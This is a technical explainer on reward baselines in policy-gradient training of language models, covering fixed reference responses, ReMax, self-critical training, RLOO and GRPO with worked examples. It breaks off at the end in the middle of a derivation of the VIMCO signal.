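# Fixed reference responses and sampled group baselines in RLOO and GRPO

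## Why compare a response's reward with others for the same prompt?

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, some procedure gives each response a score called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because for every prompt x it defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. For open-ended requests, it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgments of which response is better.

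Most algorithms subtract a number, called the baseline, from the reward before passing it to the optimizer. The difference is called the advantage. The baseline often comes from the same prompt. It may be the reward of one particular response to that prompt, called the reference response, such as an answer that a person wrote. Or it may be the average reward of several responses that the policy has just sampled, as in REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is especially popular for training models to reason. Algorithms compare responses to the same prompt because of how a reward becomes a parameter update and what a learned reward measures.

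### From a reward to a gradient

Take a single prompt. The policy's expected reward on it is

J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y),

where the sum runs over every possible response. Training should move the parameters θ in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The reward of a given text does not depend on θ, only its probability does, so

∇J = Σ r(x,y) · ∇π(y|x).

No computer can evaluate this sum, since there are far too many possible texts, and in this form it is not an average that sampling could estimate. An identity from calculus, ∇π = π · ∇log π, turns it into one:

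∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[r · s], with s = ∇log π(y|x).

The vector s is the score function, which has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that makes the response y more likely. Each training step samples a response from the policy, multiplies its score function by its reward, and moves the parameters in the direction of the product. A positive reward makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The product from a single sample is a noisy but unbiased estimate of ∇J, meaning that its average over samples equals the true gradient.

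This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and which included a baseline from the start. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the name to a formula with three factors: a nonnegative factor (the learning rate), an "offset reinforcement" (the reward minus a baseline) and a "characteristic eligibility" (the score function).

The derivation treats a whole response as one action, although a language model produces text one token at a time. The derivation is still exact, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and s is the sum of the tokens' gradients. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this stage, treats each token as a separate action and each partial text as a state. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that this token-level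 treatment is unnecessary when the reward model scores only finished texts. In its experiments with Llama and Pythia models, treating the full response as one action preserved performance. Each response then has one reward, one score function and one advantage.

One property of the score function matters for everything that follows: over the policy's own samples it averages to zero. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the proof in a line, which for whole responses reads

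E[s] = Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always sum to one, so no change of parameters can make every response more likely at once.

### What a learned reward measures

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either one a number. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairs, through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 at

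P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

the logistic function of the reward gap. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferences in the data are as probable as possible under this formula. The gap then has a concrete reading, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses directly: the reward model predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one, and that same output serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

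Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the logistic formula above from a model of how raters choose. Suppose a rater perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the formula follows exactly. The raters' noise therefore sets the unit of reward. At a gap of 0.2, raters prefer the better response about 55% of the time. At a gap of 2 the figure is 88%, and at 4 it is 98%. Doubling every reward would change these predictions, so the comparison data determine the size of a gap, at least to the extent that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters.

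No amount of pairwise data can determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. Adding the same constant c to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every gap between them unchanged, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂, so every predicted preference stays the same too. This constant, the per-prompt offset, can differ from prompt to prompt because raters compare responses only within a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that a preference alone doesn't show whether both responses were good, both were poor, or one was good and one poor.

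Developers can fix the reward's level by convention. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference action makes the best-fitting reward unique. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes adding a bias to the reward model so that demonstrations by human labelers scored zero on average before reinforcement learning began. But a single bias shifts the rewards for all prompts equally, so it doesn't change the differences between their offsets.

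### Two prompts with different levels

The invented numbers below are a running example. For each of two prompts, the policy sampled four responses, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scored them and one reference response.

| | Rewards of the four samples | Average | Deviations from the average | Reward of the reference response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.2 | 7.2 | −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 7.1 |
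| Prompt B | −3, −1, 1, −1 | −1 | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 0 |

Comparison data do not support reading the table as good responses to A and bad responses to B. Subtracting 8.2 from every reward on prompt A would give the samples scores of −1.2, −1.0, −0.8 and −1.0, around the same average as B's, and the reward model would fit the raters' choices exactly as well as before.

The data do show that rewards deviate from their average ten times as much on prompt B as on prompt A. A's responses hardly differ, so raters should prefer the best sample to the worst only about 60% of the time, while B's differ enough that raters should prefer the best about 98% of the time.

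Real reward models' average scores also differ widely between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation in reward scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share was 34% to 64% for six reward models on the validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, and about zero for human ratings of the same responses. Three of the six models had learned from absolute ratings, so the freedom that pairwise training leaves in each prompt's reward level cannot fully explain the differences.

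How much of this variation is noise depends on how the rewards are used. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe the offset as noise that an ideal algorithm should filter out, and advise against directly comparing responses to different prompts. That is too strong when selecting training data from responses to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of twelve separately generated reference responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of responses on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset. The rankings within prompts did not change, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt averages evidently carried some information about which prompts had better responses. That information doesn't help a policy gradient, which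 can only shift probability among responses to the same prompt.

### What the offset does to the gradient

With an offset c in the reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is

E[(r + c) · s] = E[r · s] + c · E[s] = E[r · s],

because the score function averages to zero. The offset drops out. The same cancellation lets an algorithm subtract a baseline without biasing the gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the response it is applied to.

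It drops out only on average, though, and a training step uses just a few samples. A policy with one parameter and two possible responses, each with probability ½, illustrates the resulting error. The good response has a reward of 1 and the bad one has a reward of 0. In the usual logistic parametrization, s is +½ for the good response and −½ for the bad one. A single sample therefore gives a gradient estimate of either 1 × ½ = 0.5 or 0 × (−½) = 0. The estimates average to the true gradient, 0.25, but each is off by 0.25.

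Adding 10 to both rewards changes the two possible estimates to 11 × ½ = 5.5 and 10 × (−½) = −5. They still average 0.25, but each one misses by 5.25, which is 21 times as far as before, and half of all steps are large and go in the wrong direction. Subtracting 0.5 from the original rewards instead makes both estimates exactly 0.25. Real policies have too many responses and parameters for this to remove all the noise, but the overall level of the rewards still affects the noise without changing the average estimate.

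In the running example, REINFORCE with raw rewards would multiply the four score functions on prompt A by 7.0, 7.2, 7.4 and 7.2. It would push every sampled response up strongly, including the worst one, and the informative difference of 0.4 between best and worst would be small next to the common push of about 7. On prompt B, it would push three of the four samples down. Compared with the version of A that scores around −1, the actual rewards add 8.2 times the average of the four score functions to the update. That average tends to zero over many draws, but it is almost never zero in a single draw. Rewards from a checker that returns 1 or 0 have no arbitrary offset, but their common level is still high on an easy prompt, where nearly every response earns a 1.

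PPO trains another network, the value function, to predict the level. Wu and colleagues proved that PPO is sensitive to the offset because this prediction has to be learned. Two equivalent reward functions can produce different updates even with the same starting value function and the same batch. The extra network also takes up memory, and Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that PPO typically has to load at once. Comparing responses to the same prompt requires no such prediction. On prompt A, the best sample beats the reference response by 7.4 − 7.1 = 0.3, and adding the same offset to both rewards leaves that difference unchanged.

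### Reference responses and reference policies

The word "reference" has a second use in this field. A reference policy is a frozen model, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and a penalty keeps the policy close to it. In the form that Ahmadian and colleagues use, the reward becomes

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response loses reward to the extent that the trained policy has made it more likely than the frozen model did. The purpose is to stop the policy from drifting into text on which the reward model is unreliable.

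A reference response is a single text that contributes only its reward to a baseline. A person may have written it, as with the reference summaries that came with the Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The reference policy or an unrelated model may also have generated it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call whatever model generates their reference responses the "reference policy", which can be confused with the frozen model in the penalty. Here, "reference policy" always means that frozen model, and the running example omits the penalty.

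Adding the same constant c to every reward for a prompt does not change the best policy under the KL-penalized objective. Rafailov and colleagues show that this policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β). Adding c multiplies each of these quantities by e^(c/β), which cancels when they are normalized to sum to one.

There are three ways to adjust rewards like those for prompts A and B. The first is to subtract the reward of one reference response, which is 7.1 on A and 0 on B. The second is to subtract the average reward of responses sampled from the policy; RLOO leaves the response being scored out of this average, while GRPO includes it. The third is to divide the result by the spread of the group's rewards, as GRPO does after subtracting, which removes the tenfold difference between A's reward gaps and B's.

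## What happens when one reference response's reward is subtracted?

In the running example, subtracting the reference response's reward gives these advantages:

| | Reward of the reference response | Advantages of the four samples | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 7.1 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prompt B | 0 | −3, −1, 1, −1 | −1 |

On prompt A, the common push of about 7 shrinks to 0.1, and the best and worst samples now move in opposite directions. On prompt B, nothing changes because the reference scores 0, so the update still pushes three of the four samples down. If the reference for B had scored −5, the advantages would have been 2, 4, 6 and 4, and the update would have pushed all four samples up. The choice of reference can therefore flip the sign of most advantages without changing the average gradient.

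### Why the average gradient stays the same

If a sampled response has reward r and log-probability gradient s, and the reference response has reward b, the gradient estimate from that sample is (r − b) · s. Its average is E[r · s] − E[b · s]. The first term is the true gradient, so the subtraction introduces no bias exactly when E[b · s] = 0.

Suppose that b is a single number for the prompt, such as the reward of a stored answer. Then

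E[b · s] = Σ π(y|x) · b · s = b · Σ π(y|x) · s = b · E[s] = 0,

since the score function averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Moving b outside the sum is possible only because the same b multiplies every response y.

The reference may also be random, for instance a response that another model has just sampled. If its draw is independent of the draw of the trained response, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

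E[b · s] = E[b] · E[s] = E[b] · 0 = 0.

The exact condition, as stated in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), is that b must be independent, given the prompt, of the response whose reward it adjusts. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) notes that the baseline may even depend on the policy's parameters θ. The optimizer does not differentiate through the advantage.

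The gradient estimate is unbiased whether the reference is a human-written answer, a wrong answer or unrelated text, because the proof doesn't depend on the reference's quality. In the earlier example, the policy has two equally likely responses. The good one has reward 1 and s = +½, the bad one has reward 0 and s = −½, and the true gradient is 0.25. With a poor reference whose reward is −3, the two possible estimates are 4 × ½ = 2 and 3 × (−½) = −1.5. With an excellent reference whose reward is 5, they are −4 × ½ = −2 and −5 × (−½) = 2.5. Both pairs average 0.25. But each estimate misses the true gradient by 1.75 with the poor reference and by 2.25 with the excellent one, compared with 0.25 with no baseline, so a reference whose reward is far from those of the policy's responses can add a lot of noise.

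### When the proof fails

The simplest failure is to use the trained sample as its own reference. Its advantage is then always zero, so the gradient estimate is also zero, although the true gradient is 0.25.

This differs from a sample that happens to match the reference. If the reference is always the good response, a sampled good response also has an advantage of zero, but a sampled bad response has an advantage of −1 and contributes −1 × (−½) = 0.5. The average is the correct 0.25 because the reference does not depend on what the policy samples.

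Choosing the reference after seeing the sample can reverse the average gradient, not just shrink it. Suppose a developer stores two references, a long one with a reward of 2 and a short one with a reward of 0, and compares each sample with the one closer to it in length. If the good response is long and the bad response is short, the good response has an advantage of 1 − 2 = −1 and gives a gradient estimate of −0.5. The bad response has an advantage of 0 and gives an estimate of 0. The average is −0.25, so training makes the good response less likely. Choosing between the same two references by coin flip would return the average to 0.25.

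Subtracting the group's best reward from every sample's reward also breaks the independence condition. In a group of two from this policy, the samples differ half of the time. The good one then gets 0 and the bad one −1, so the average gradient per sample is 0.125, half the true value. A similar-looking rule in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, satisfies the condition, at least before an optional division by the group's standard deviation. It gives an advantage only to the best response in the group, equal to its lead over the second best. This rule is meant for a different objective, the expected reward of the best response among k attempts. For that objective, the number subtracted for each response is the best reward among the *others*, which does not depend on the response itself.

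POISE, a method from Choi and colleagues, predicts a prompt's expected reward from the policy's internal activations, including those it produces while writing a response. Because these activations depend on the response, using the prediction as that response's own baseline would bias the gradient. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and uses the activations from each to predict the baseline for the other.

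The proof also assumes that the samples come from the same distribution whose score function enters the update. Sampling procedures often violate this slightly. Top-p sampling, for example, drops the least likely tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A simplified version that works on whole responses shows the effect. Let K be the set of responses that remain possible and π(K) their total probability under the policy. The average score function is then

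Σ [π(y|x) / π(K)] · ∇log π(y|x) = ∇π(K) / π(K) = ∇log π(K),

where the sum runs over K. This is the direction that makes the remaining responses more likely as a group, and it is generally not zero. Multiplying it by b no longer gives zero either, so the level of the baseline does shift the average gradient. The shift is small as long as the policy's updates barely change π(K).

### Where the reference can come from

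A dataset may already contain a response to each prompt, often one that a person wrote. Developers can compute this reference response's reward once per prompt and store it. The reward does not change as the policy trains. If a checker returns only 0 or 1, the reward also carries little information, because a correct reference solution scores 1 on every prompt. Subtracting it gives correct samples an advantage of 0 and incorrect samples an advantage of −1, however hard the problem is.

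A frozen model can supply reference responses for prompts that have no written answer. This takes one generation and one reward computation per prompt before training. Like a written answer, the reference stays fixed as the policy changes, but its reward does reflect how well the frozen model handles the prompt. Developers can also store several responses and average their rewards, as Choi and colleagues did with eight per prompt in an experiment on gradient noise. Contrastive rewards (a modification of PPO) and PVPO (a 2025 method for training agents) also use the rewards of responses generated in advance.

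The third common choice is the current policy's greedy response, generated by taking the most probable token at each step. It requires generating a new response and computing its reward each time training visits the prompt, but no gradient computation. This keeps the baseline up to date as the policy changes.

The difference appears once training has made progress. Suppose the rewards of the four samples on prompt B rise by 4, to 1, 3, 5 and 3. The stored reference still scores 0, so the average advantage is now 3, and much of the common push that the baseline should remove has returned. A greedy response would probably have improved along with the samples.

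A fixed reference is useful for measuring progress, however. The average advantage on prompt B has risen from −1 to 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the reward model is right, raters should now prefer a sample of average reward to the reference about 95% of the time, up from about 27%. Deviations from the group average are −2, 0, 2 and 0 both times. They always average zero, so we can't use them to tell whether the policy has improved.

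Developers who train with group baselines can still log the raw rewards, which rise too. But the raw average also changes when a batch contains more prompts like A, whose rewards are high for reasons that may be unrelated to quality. Subtracting a fixed reference's reward removes the per-prompt offset, although the result then depends on how good each prompt's reference is. A greedy reference can't be used to measure progress, because the average advantage over it only compares the policy's random samples with its own most probable choices at the same point in training.

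### Self-critical sequence training

The greedy reference comes from image captioning. Rennie and colleagues trained recurrent networks to write one-sentence captions, using a reward called CIDEr that measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions of the same image. Their method, self-critical sequence training, sampled one caption for each training image and generated another greedily. It then multiplied the sampled caption's score function by that caption's CIDEr reward minus the greedy caption's. The method needed one extra forward pass and no second network to predict rewards.

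The experiments used MSCOCO, a public set of captioned photographs, with 113,287 for training and 5,000 for testing. Over four runs, the average CIDEr score was 110.4 for plain REINFORCE, 113.2 for REINFORCE with a learned baseline and 113.8 for self-critical training. Most of the gain over plain REINFORCE thus came from having a reasonable baseline, and using the greedy caption's reward instead of a learned baseline added 0.6 points. On the official test server, a combination of four self-critically trained networks raised the best result from 104.9 to 114.7.

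During the first pass through the data, the greedy baseline produced noisier gradients than the learned baseline. Most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption, so the greedy baseline was too high. Later, it generally produced less noisy gradients than the learned baseline.

Rennie and colleagues also argued that the greedy baseline forces the network to improve its greedy output in particular, which is what users see at test time. The independence proof contradicts this as a claim about the average gradient, because under any valid baseline that is the gradient of the *sampled* captions' expected reward. Their results on one of the attention-based networks fit the proof, since reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap between greedy decoding and beam search, which tracks several partial captions at once, with or without the greedy baseline. Beam search led by 1.5 CIDEr points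 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it led by 0.3 points with the greedy baseline, 0.1 with the learned baseline and 0.3 with plain REINFORCE.

A finer version of the method uses a separate baseline for each word. To compute each baseline, the network keeps the words sampled before that word and completes the caption greedily. The baseline depends on the earlier words but not on the word it adjusts, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased. This version brought no significant further gain on MSCOCO.

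### ReMax

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ReMax*, applied the greedy reference to large language models as a replacement for PPO. For each prompt x, the algorithm does the following:

1. Sample a response y from the policy.
2. Generate the greedy response ȳ from the same policy.
3. Score both with the reward model and compute the advantage A = r(x,y) − r(x,ȳ).
4. Update the parameters in the direction A · ∇log π(y|x).

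Li and colleagues subtracted the reference response's reward because reward levels were uneven. In one small batch of prompts and responses from Llama-2-7B, rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. After a full pass through the training data, they still ranged from −8.125 to 7.56. These ranges show how large the multipliers in plain REINFORCE can become, but they don't measure the per-prompt offset alone because they mix differences between prompts with differences between responses. Plain REINFORCE diverged when Li and colleagues used it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It did not diverge on Llama-2-7B, but it reached lower rewards than ReMax.

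Their first proposition states that the ReMax gradient is unbiased. The proof is the one above: once the prompt and the parameters are given, greedy decoding can produce only one response, so its reward is a constant. The proposition also bounds the variance by

c · r_max² · T² · S² / N,

where r_max is the largest absolute reward, T the response length in tokens, S a bound on the size of each token's score function, N the number of prompts in the batch, and c a constant. This bound does not show that the baseline reduces noise. The proof arrives at c = 4 by allowing r − b to be as large as 2 · r_max, and the same steps without a baseline would give c = 1. Li and colleagues proved an actual reduction only for a choice between two responses, and only under a condition on how likely the better one already is.

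The experiments also depart a little from the proposition. In the Llama runs, Li and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, so the responses were not sampled exactly from the policy.

The greedy response doesn't need to be complete, because any independent reference is valid. Li and colleagues proposed stopping it early to save time. In their illustration, a full answer to a question about Microsoft scored 0.55 and its first half scored 0.18, a small difference compared with the range of rewards in a batch. A truncated reference leaves the gradient unbiased but may make it noisier.

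The comparison with PPO used Llama-2-7B and a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness:

| | PPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated GPU memory | 319 GB | 172 GB |
| Training time on four GPUs, best workable setting | 2.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Training time with optimizer data in CPU memory | 2.9 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Win rate against the starting model | 78.3% | 81.4% |

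A 7-billion-parameter model in training needs about 147 GB for its parameters, gradients, optimizer data and intermediate results, whereas a frozen one needs about 12.6 GB. PPO trains two such models, the policy and the value function, and also holds a frozen reward model and a frozen reference policy. ReMax drops the value function, so it needs 54% as much memory as PPO.

The speed advantage has two sources. PPO did not fit on the four 80 GB GPUs unless its optimizer data moved to the slower CPU memory, whereas ReMax did. That accounts for part of the 1.6-fold speedup, and with the same arrangement for both, ReMax was about 1.45 times as fast. The rest comes from the work in each step. If t_gen is the time to generate a response and t_back the time for one model's training pass, the costs are roughly

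PPO: t_gen + 2 · t_back

ReMax: 2 · t_gen + t_back.

ReMax therefore takes less time per step only when generating a response is quicker than a training pass. That was true here, where prompts and responses together were limited to 512 tokens, but it may not be true for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

The win rates come from GPT-4, which compared each method's responses to 805 prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached 68.3%. ReMax's lead of 3.1 points over PPO is weak evidence that it is better, since the choice of prompts alone gives each of their win rates a standard error of about 1.4 points. ReMax and PPO also reached comparable rewards during training. The results support ReMax as an equivalent of PPO on this task that needs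 fewer computing resources.

### Greedy baselines in 2025 and 2026

Group methods have since replaced ReMax as the usual way to avoid a value function. Choi and colleagues count GRPO and its variants among the most widely used algorithms for training with checkable rewards. In July 2026, verl still offered ReMax, along with GRPO and RLOO, among its many ways to compute advantages. One drawback of ReMax is that it generates one whole response only to obtain its reward, while a group method that samples two responses can train on both.

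Subtracting the greedy response's reward has another weakness when rewards are 0 or 1. If the policy solves a problem 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6, but the greedy response scores either 1 or 0. When the greedy response is correct, correct samples get an advantage of 0 and incorrect ones get −1. When it is wrong, correct samples get 1 and incorrect ones get 0. A small change in the policy can change whether the greedy response is correct, which shifts every sample's advantage by 1.

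*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reimplemented six algorithms in one framework and used each to train a model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. On 821 held-out problems from the same collection, single-attempt success rates were 23.8% for ReMax, 25.1% for GRPO and 28.1% for RLOO. The paper suggests that ReMax's lower rate is likely due to variability in the greedy response's reward, which is either 0 or 1, but it did not test this explanation. It describes the differences between the algorithms as slight overall.

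Greedy baselines still suit some tasks. In *CoRoVA*, Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used self-critical training for code completion. They trained a small network that compresses relevant code from elsewhere in the project into a few vectors for a frozen language model. The reward combined exact match with a continuous score for how few edits separate the completion from the true code, so the baseline can take values other than 0 and 1. They chose the greedy baseline because code-completion tools normally decode greedily and because GRPO would have required gradients for several samples per prompt.

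In captioning, the term "self-critical" now also covers training without the greedy reference. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information* (2026) describes its training as self-critical, but it subtracts the average reward of the captions that beam search returns.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) combines a deterministic response with a sampled group. Its models must produce output that fits a formal grammar, such as a fixed data format. For each input, the group contains several valid outputs sampled from the policy and the top beam-search result. Each output's baseline is the average reward of the others. The beam-search result is a legitimate reference for the sampled outputs because it does not depend on what the policy sampled.

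But the update also trains on the beam-search output. That output is not a random draw from the policy, so its term does not estimate the gradient of expected reward. The term makes the output more likely whenever its reward is above the samples' average. The sampled outputs are also a problem, because they come from the grammar-constrained policy while the update uses the score function of the unconstrained one, whose average over those samples is generally not zero. The method still raised scores across three tasks by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained models' constrained greedy decoding.

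## How are leave-one-out and group-mean baselines related to a single reference?

Instead of generating a separate reference response, RLOO samples k responses from the policy, trains on all of them, and uses each one as a reference for the rest. The baseline for response i is the average reward of the other k − 1 responses:

b_i = (1/(k−1)) · Σ r_j, summed over all j ≠ i.

Subtracting this average gives the same result as subtracting each of the other rewards in turn and averaging the differences:

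r_i − b_i = (1/(k−1)) · Σ (r_i − r_j), summed over all j ≠ i.

The two sides are equal because r_i appears k − 1 times in the sum. Each difference r_i − r_j is the advantage that response i would have if response j were its only reference, so the leave-one-out advantage is the average of k − 1 single-reference advantages. On prompt B of the running example, the best sample scores 1 and the others score −3, −1 and −1. Its advantages over them are 4, 2 and 2, which average 2.67.

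| | Rewards | Leave-one-out baselines | Leave-one-out advantages | Deviations from the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.2 | 7.27, 7.2, 7.13, 7.2 | −0.27, 0, 0.27, 0 | −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 |
| Prompt B | −3, −1, 1, −1 | −0.33, −1, −1.67, −1 | −2.67, 0, 2.67, 0 | −2, 0, 2, 0 |

The leave-one-out baseline differs between responses in a group. On prompt B, the best sample has the lowest baseline, −1.67, because its own high reward is left out of the average, and the worst sample has the highest. The advantages still sum to zero in every group, because each r_i − r_j in one response's advantage cancels with an r_j − r_i in another's. The stored references, by contrast, gave average advantages of 0.1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B.

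### The gradient as an average over pairs

RLOO multiplies each advantage by the response's score function and averages over the group. Replacing each advantage with its average of differences gives

ĝ = (1/k) · Σ (r_i − b_i) · s_i = (1/(k(k−1))) · Σ (r_i − r_j) · s_i,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. Any two responses appear in it twice, once in each order, and together those two terms are

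(r_i − r_j) · s_i + (r_j − r_i) · s_j = (r_i − r_j)(s_i − s_j).

A group contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, so the estimate becomes

ĝ = the average over all pairs of ½ (r_i − r_j)(s_i − s_j).

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove this formula in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* and point out that it makes the estimate a U-statistic. A U-statistic is calculated by applying the same function to every pair (or larger subset) of a sample and averaging the results. The theory of U-statistics, which dates from 1948, can also be used to calculate how noisy the estimate is.

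The vector s_i − s_j is the direction that most quickly raises the probability of response i relative to response j. Each pair therefore shifts probability from the worse response to the better one, in proportion to the reward gap, and a tied pair contributes nothing. On prompt B, the rewards of the best and worst samples differ by 4, so their pair contributes 2 · (s_3 − s_1). Each middle sample has a reward 2 above the worst and 2 below the best, so its score function cancels. The average over the six pairs is 0.67 · (s_3 − s_1). On prompt A, it is 0.067 · (s_3 − s_1).

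With k = 2 there is only one pair, and each response is the other's single reference.

### Why random, shared baselines cause no bias

The leave-one-out baseline does not bias the gradient, even though it changes with every draw and each reward enters the baselines of all the other responses. If we hold the other k − 1 responses fixed and let only response i vary, its baseline b_i is a constant, like the reward of a stored reference, so the average of b_i · s_i is zero. This is true whatever the other responses are, so it is also true on average over them.

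The k terms of the estimate depend on one another, because a very high reward for one response lowers the advantages of all the others. But the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent, so this dependence can affect only the noise in the estimate.

The pair form leads to the same conclusion. Writing g for the true gradient, the average of one pair's contribution is

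½ (E[r_i s_i] − E[r_i s_j] − E[r_j s_i] + E[r_j s_j]) = ½ (g − 0 − 0 + g) = g.

The two middle terms vanish because one response's reward is independent of the other's score function.

We can check this on the policy with two equally likely responses. In a group of two, the two samples match half the time, and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the good response has an advantage of 1 and contributes 1 × ½, the bad one has an advantage of −1 and contributes −1 × (−½), and the estimate is their average, 0.5. Averaged over all groups, the estimate is 0.25, which is the true gradient.

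### Including a response in its own baseline

GRPO subtracts the average of all k rewards, r̄, which includes the reward of the response being scored. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, relate this to RLOO in two steps. The k rewards add up to r_i + (k−1) · b_i, so

r̄ = (r_i + (k−1) · b_i) / k,

and therefore

r_i − r̄ = ((k−1)/k) · (r_i − b_i).

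The equality holds exactly for every response in every group. In the table, k is 4, so each deviation from the group mean is three quarters of the leave-one-out advantage.

The group-mean baseline violates the independence condition because r̄ contains r_i. Since r_i has weight 1/k in r̄, the average of r̄ · s_i is g/k and the expected gradient is g − g/k. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) state this in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* as (k−1)/k times the true gradient, so the bias reduces the expected gradient's magnitude but doesn't change its direction.

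Because the score function averages to zero, the true gradient E[r · s] is the covariance between the reward r and the score function s. RLOO estimates it with the usual unbiased sample covariance, which divides by k − 1, while the group-mean version divides by k.

For groups of k responses, the factor (k−1)/k is 1/2 when k is 2, 7/8 when k is 8 and 63/64 when k is 64. DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, uses groups of 64. If all groups have the same size, every prompt's expected gradient shrinks by the same factor, and multiplying the learning rate for the group-mean update by k/(k−1) makes it identical to the leave-one-out update.

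This correction has limits. Gong and colleagues change the group size during training. With a group-mean baseline, going from 4 to 16 responses would lengthen the average step by 25% at the same learning rate. Their leave-one-out baseline avoids this. If group sizes differ between prompts in the same batch, no single learning rate can correct all the factors. When the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is part of the reward, the factor shrinks it along with the rest of the reward. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the training loss as a separate term, which the factor does not shrink, so with groups of two the penalty counts twice as much relative to the reward.

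GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes both this division and GRPO's division by response length in a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Without the length division, a response's score function is again the sum over its tokens. The resulting gradient estimate is RLOO's multiplied by (k−1)/k. The paper's appendix requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled text, but it uses the full group mean, which does depend on it. The argument still holds because the appendix then shows that the result equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

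By the identity, leaving a response's own reward out of the group mean multiplies all advantages by the same number when the group size is fixed, even if the algorithm still divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives a common description of the difference when it compares GRPO to grading on a curve that includes one's own score. It advises practitioners to expect only slightly cleaner training from leaving that score out, but even that is too much to expect from a constant rescaling. Larger differences between full GRPO and RLOO must come from other parts of the algorithms.

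### How the estimator reached language models

The idea of building each sample's baseline from the other samples came from research on models with hidden variables. In *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, Mnih and Rezende (2016) trained networks that explain an observation, such as an image, through discrete hidden variables. For each observation, they drew K settings of these variables and maximized the logarithm of the average of K values f_1, …, f_K, where f_j measures how well setting j explains the observation.

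A simple gradient estimate multiplies the score functions of all K samples by the same number, the logarithm of the average, so a sample that explains the observation well gets no more weight than one that explains it badly. Mnih and Rezende instead gave each sample its own baseline, which is the same logarithm with f_j replaced by the average of the other K − 1 values. Their proof that this adds no bias holds the other samples fixed, as in the argument above. The baseline required no extra network and almost no extra computation. A geometric average of the other values worked slightly better than an arithmetic one.

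Their method, VIMCO, becomes RLOO if the logarithm is removed and the average is arithmetic. The signal for sample j is then

Replacing f_j with the average of the other values changes the group mean by 1/K of the difference between f_j and that average: (1/K) · (f_1 + … + f_K) − (1/K) · (the sum of the other values + their average) = (1/K) · (f_j − the average of the others).

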